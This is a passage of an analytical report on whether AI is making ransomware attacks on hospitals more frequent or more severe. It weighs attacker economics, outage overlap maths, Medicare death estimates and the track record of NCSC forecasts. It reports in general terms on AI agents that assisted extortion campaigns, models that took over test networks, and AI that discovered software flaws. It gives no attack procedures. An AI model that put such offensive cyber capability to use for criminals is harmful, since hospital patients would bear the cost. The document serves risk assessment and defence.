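This threshold has the strongest evidence. The criminal Anthropic caught in 2025 may have attacked 17 or more organisations in a month, and in November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI was making attackers faster and cutting their costs. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier, letting the same people achieve more.

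Working faster leads to more attacks only if the attacker was short of time. Suppose an affiliate can buy access to 15 victims a year and needs two weeks for each, or 30 weeks in all. If AI halves his working time, he finishes in 15 weeks but still has only 15 victims. To attack more, he needs access to more victims, and enough of them must pay the ransom.

The attacker could also use the free weeks to lock systems he would once have left running to save himself work. Attacks would stay at 15 while outages rose, and a count of victims named on criminals' websites would not show the increase.

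The measure to track is therefore the number of outages. The Health Management Academy found 12 attacks that disrupted care at US hospitals in 2025. If the true rate stayed at 12 a year, about one year in fifty would have 20 or more by chance, compared with about four years in five if the rate doubled. But there were 21 in 2023, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work. A high count would be convincing evidence that AI had made these attacks more frequent only if investigators also found that AI had done much of the work in many of them.

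### Beginners complete an attack

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* rated how much AI would help different kinds of attacker over the next two years. The agency expected AI to help beginners a good deal with getting into accounts and devices, but not to improve their ability to move through a network afterwards.

Several AI models, including the open-weight Kimi K3, have taken over AISI's small, weakly defended test network without human help.

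There is much less evidence from real crime. JADEPUFFER's operator made mistakes that looked amateurish, but he returned within weeks with purpose-built ransomware and may not have been a beginner. No public report describes an unskilled person using AI to shut down an organisation the size of a hospital.

Beginners would increase the number of attackers much more than the number of successful attacks. Suppose 50 criminals carry out 20 successful attacks a year. If 200 beginners join them, each making 10 attempts a year and succeeding 0.5 per cent of the time, they add 10 successful attacks. The number of attackers grows fivefold, while the number of successful attacks rises by half.

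Beginners would also struggle to get paid without a known group's name, and they are more likely than the established Russian-speaking gangs to live where police can arrest them. But they could still attack some organisations, including small rural hospitals.

A criminal case could settle whether AI agents let people carry out attacks they lack the skill to do themselves. Investigators would need to recover the instructions a suspect gave an agent and establish that he could not have done the work himself. Growth in the number of ransomware groups is weaker evidence, because many of the 42 new names that Check Point counted in the third quarter of 2026 may belong to experienced criminals.

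### A model succeeds against active defenders

No published test shows a model defeating a security team that is trying to stop it. OpenAI's models partly succeeded against real defenders at Hugging Face, but one incident doesn't show how often a model would succeed.

An agent that sets off alarms can still succeed if it finishes the attack before the security team responds.

This threshold would matter most to large hospital groups that pay for constant monitoring, and least to hospitals with nobody watching at night, where a model would have no active defenders to beat. By the Sophos figures, even an unstoppable attacker would succeed less than twice as often as attackers do now. The larger danger is that criminals could attack whole hospital groups, which would expose many more patients.

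Evaluators could test whether a model has reached this threshold by running it many times on a cyber range defended by a professional team that does not know when the attack will begin. Human attackers would have to face the same team, or the result would show only how good the defenders were. Outside the laboratory, a steady fall in the share of attacks that large organisations stop would also suggest that the threshold had been reached.

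### Many attacks at once

The formula for yearly harm treats every attack as a separate event, which works as long as other hospitals can take the patients. Even a single attack can overwhelm staff. McGlave and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on CommonSpirit Health, the second-largest US hospital chain, during which emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 for help because they were "drowning" in patients.

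It would take a very large rise in separate attacks for two to strike the same area at once by chance. Suppose each attack hits one of about 300 US hospital regions at random and causes a three-week outage. A second outage overlaps with the first if it begins within three weeks before or after it, a window of six weeks. With N attacks a year,

**overlaps in the same region per year ≈ N²/2 × 6/52 × 1/300**

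Twelve attacks a year would produce one such overlap about every 36 years, and 24 attacks would produce one about every nine years. At 120 attacks a year, nearly three overlaps would occur annually. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of attacks, so ten times as many attacks cause a hundred times as many overlaps. Real regions vary greatly in size, and attacks would coincide more often in the large ones.

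A shortage of recovery specialists might come sooner, because they serve the whole country and many industries. A wave of attacks on banks or factories could then lengthen hospital outages even if attacks on health care did not increase.

Attackers have already caused outages at many hospitals at once without AI, by breaking into a system the hospitals shared. This happened in Ireland in 2021 and again in May 2024, when an attack cut off records at about 140 US hospitals. There is no public evidence that AI has played a part in such an attack. Criminals have little reason to disable neighbouring hospitals in the same week, since doing so draws more police attention without making each victim more willing to pay.

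An early sign would be hospitals taking longer to recover in months with many attacks elsewhere. Clearer evidence would be separate attacks forcing several neighbouring hospitals to divert ambulances, with more deaths per attack than usual.

### New flaws in shared software

Models can already find unknown flaws in widely used software, as GPT-6 Astra did before its release. In late October 2026, governments and companies worked on urgent updates after people using AI found two critical flaws in a programming language used by 70 per cent of the world's websites, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). But no public report describes criminals disabling hospitals with a flaw that AI discovered.

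If AI let attackers exploit software flaws that have no patch yet, attacks could become both more frequent and more severe, because installing updates would not help and every hospital that used the same software would be exposed in the same week.

After finding a flaw, criminals still have to take over the network and lock it to cause an outage. Some would prefer to steal data from many victims quickly instead, as Clop does. The manufacturer might also find the flaw first.

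ABC News reports that the NCSC expects AI to do more to extend existing methods than to find new flaws. For hospitals, flaws that already have a fix may be the larger problem. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* warned in May 2025 that attackers were starting to use newly disclosed flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten this time further. The number of fixes is also rising. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. A hospital that needs months to test and install each fix could fall further behind as manufacturers get better at finding flaws.

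To confirm that attackers had crossed this threshold, investigators would have to trace outages at several unrelated hospitals to one flaw the manufacturer had not known about, and then show that a model had found it. The last step would be the hardest because, while a closed model's developer might have records of the discovery, a criminal running an open-weight model on his own computer would leave no such records with anyone else.

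### An illustration with Medicare deaths

The table gives rough estimates of how many deaths more frequent attacks and more severe attacks could each add. It starts from the estimate of about one extra Medicare death a month from attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Of the 74 attacks in the working paper, 31 were severe. The rise in deaths for those 31 was 1.7 times the average for all attacks (1.28 ÷ 0.77) with one control group and 1.5 times (1.87 ÷ 1.23) with the other. The table uses a factor of 1.6.

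| Illustration, not a forecast | Calculation | Medicare deaths per month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks as in 2016–2021 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as many attacks | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Every attack as harmful as the severe ones | 1 × 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1 × 2 × 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Twice as many attacks, each half as harmful | 1 × 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

Severity has limited room to rise because 31 of the 74 attacks were already severe, whereas the number of attacks has no such limit. Assuming that each attack exposed the same number of patients, making the other 43 severe would multiply deaths by only 2.4 (74 ÷ 31), even if those 43 had originally harmed nobody.

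But the calculation keeps the number of hospitals per attack fixed. If each attack reached twice as many hospitals, deaths would double. An AI model that could beat active defenders, or a flaw in shared software, could let each attack reach more hospitals and so raise severity by far more than a factor of 1.6. The calculation also leaves out overlapping attacks, which could make each outage more dangerous as the number of attacks grew.

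The starting figure is uncertain, and it omits younger patients, later arrivals and people whom ambulances took elsewhere. If the working paper's estimates for deaths within 30 days are closer to the truth, there was only one extra death every four and a half to eight months. The estimates for severe attacks also have wide margins of error. The ratios come from the working paper, while the monthly figure comes from the published version.

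The figure is also old, though perhaps not badly out of date. The 74 attacks come to about 12 a year, matching the Health Management Academy's count of disruptive attacks in 2025. The academy leaves out attacks with no publicly known effect on care, so the total for hospitals that year was probably higher. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact results of their much more detailed risk models, and the same caution applies to this table.

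### Official forecasts and how they have held up

The NCSC has made some of the most specific official forecasts about AI and ransomware. It uses a probability scale common to British intelligence analysts, on which "unlikely" means about 25–35 per cent, "likely" 55–75 per cent, "highly likely" 80–90 per cent, and "almost certain" at least 95 per cent.

In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, and would likely contribute to the global ransomware threat. Ransomware did increase in both years. In Britain, cyberattacks that the NCSC classed as nationally significant rose from 89 to 204 in the year to August 2025, according to Insurance Times.

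Whether AI caused the increase is much less clear. The NCSC's 2024 assessment proposed that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a weak test, because attacks also increase for other reasons, such as a group finding a new way into many companies.

The next year's figures show the problem with this test. In the year to August 2026, when models became much better at hacking, the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents, Constantin reports. If the agency classified incidents the same way as before, that was a fall of 61 per cent, but it would be odd to conclude that attackers had stopped using AI effectively. Such totals are also a poor guide to ransomware because they include attacks by governments. In a lecture summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's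 chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. He said that about three quarters of them were probably linked to states.

In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC underestimated how soon AI would take over skilled work. It expected AI to give organised criminals minimal help with moving through a network, which it thought would continue to rely on human expertise. Nineteen months later, Anthropic described an agent that had worked at every stage of an extortion campaign. The NCSC had, however, stated that it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI.

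The NCSC's 2025 assessment, which does not mention ransomware by name, judged it unlikely that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 and expected that skilled people would still have to take part. JADEPUFFER doesn't clearly contradict this forecast, because a person prepared the attack and the agent's work was not very advanced. GPT-6.2 Astra's success in AISI's December test comes closer to contradicting it, although nobody was defending that network. No criminal is known to have done the same. The forecast may still prove right about crime, but it now looks too cautious about what models could do.

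In November 2026 the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Martin reports that the NCSC's annual review, published the same month, called it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Health care is part of that infrastructure, so one such attack on one hospital would fulfil the forecast, and we can infer little from it about how common these attacks will be.

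Horne went further when he launched the review, warning of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws to match the surge in discoveries, but the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that month. Both could be true if criminals were using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand.

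The NCSC's language has since become stronger. In December it published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. But it still considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals, though highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). This fits the evidence that skilled criminals are working faster, and fits less well with a sudden turn towards hospitals.

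### Does attack or defence gain more?

AI also helps defenders, and the NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". According to Martin, it believes this because defenders run the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what behaviour is acceptable on it. The British government has begun using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. A trial planned for four weeks grew into a larger project that found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks.

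Hospitals have less of this advantage than many other organisations because they depend heavily on their suppliers. They also find it harder to restrict what staff do on the network, because an emergency doctor may need any patient's record within seconds. A defence that works well in an office could lead to deaths on a ward if it delays treatment, as new security measures may have done at US hospitals after data breaches.

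The benefits of AI will also be uneven. In 2025 the NCSC thought there was only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. It was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with attackers and a large number that were more vulnerable. AI may therefore favour defenders at a hospital group with a good security team and attackers at a small hospital without one. Affiliates collect access wherever they can get it, so improving the average hospital's defences would not protect the weakest hospitals.

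AI had not produced a visible rise in US hospital outages by September 2026, although models had improved enormously. This is the best argument that AI will change little. Attackers still need access and victims who will pay. The lack of a rise is good evidence against a large effect so far, but weaker evidence about 2027, because the models that can take over a hardened network are only months old and criminals do not yet have open-weight versions of them.

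The harm to patients also depends more on how long an outage lasts than on how sophisticated the attack was, as the long recovery from Ireland's fairly ordinary attack suggests. Faster recovery could therefore offset a large rise in attacks. For example, 24 outages of 10 days add up to the same 240 days without computers as 12 outages of 20 days. Deaths might still rise, however. The Medicare study measured deaths among patients who were in hospital when an attack began, and many of them may have been harmed in the first few days. Halving the length of an outage would not help those patients, but staff who had practised working on paper could help them from the first hour.

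McGlave and colleagues recommend minimum security standards to make successful attacks less likely, and compulsory planning for outages to make those attacks less harmful. The standards might not stop attackers who used a previously unknown flaw, but the planning would still protect patients.
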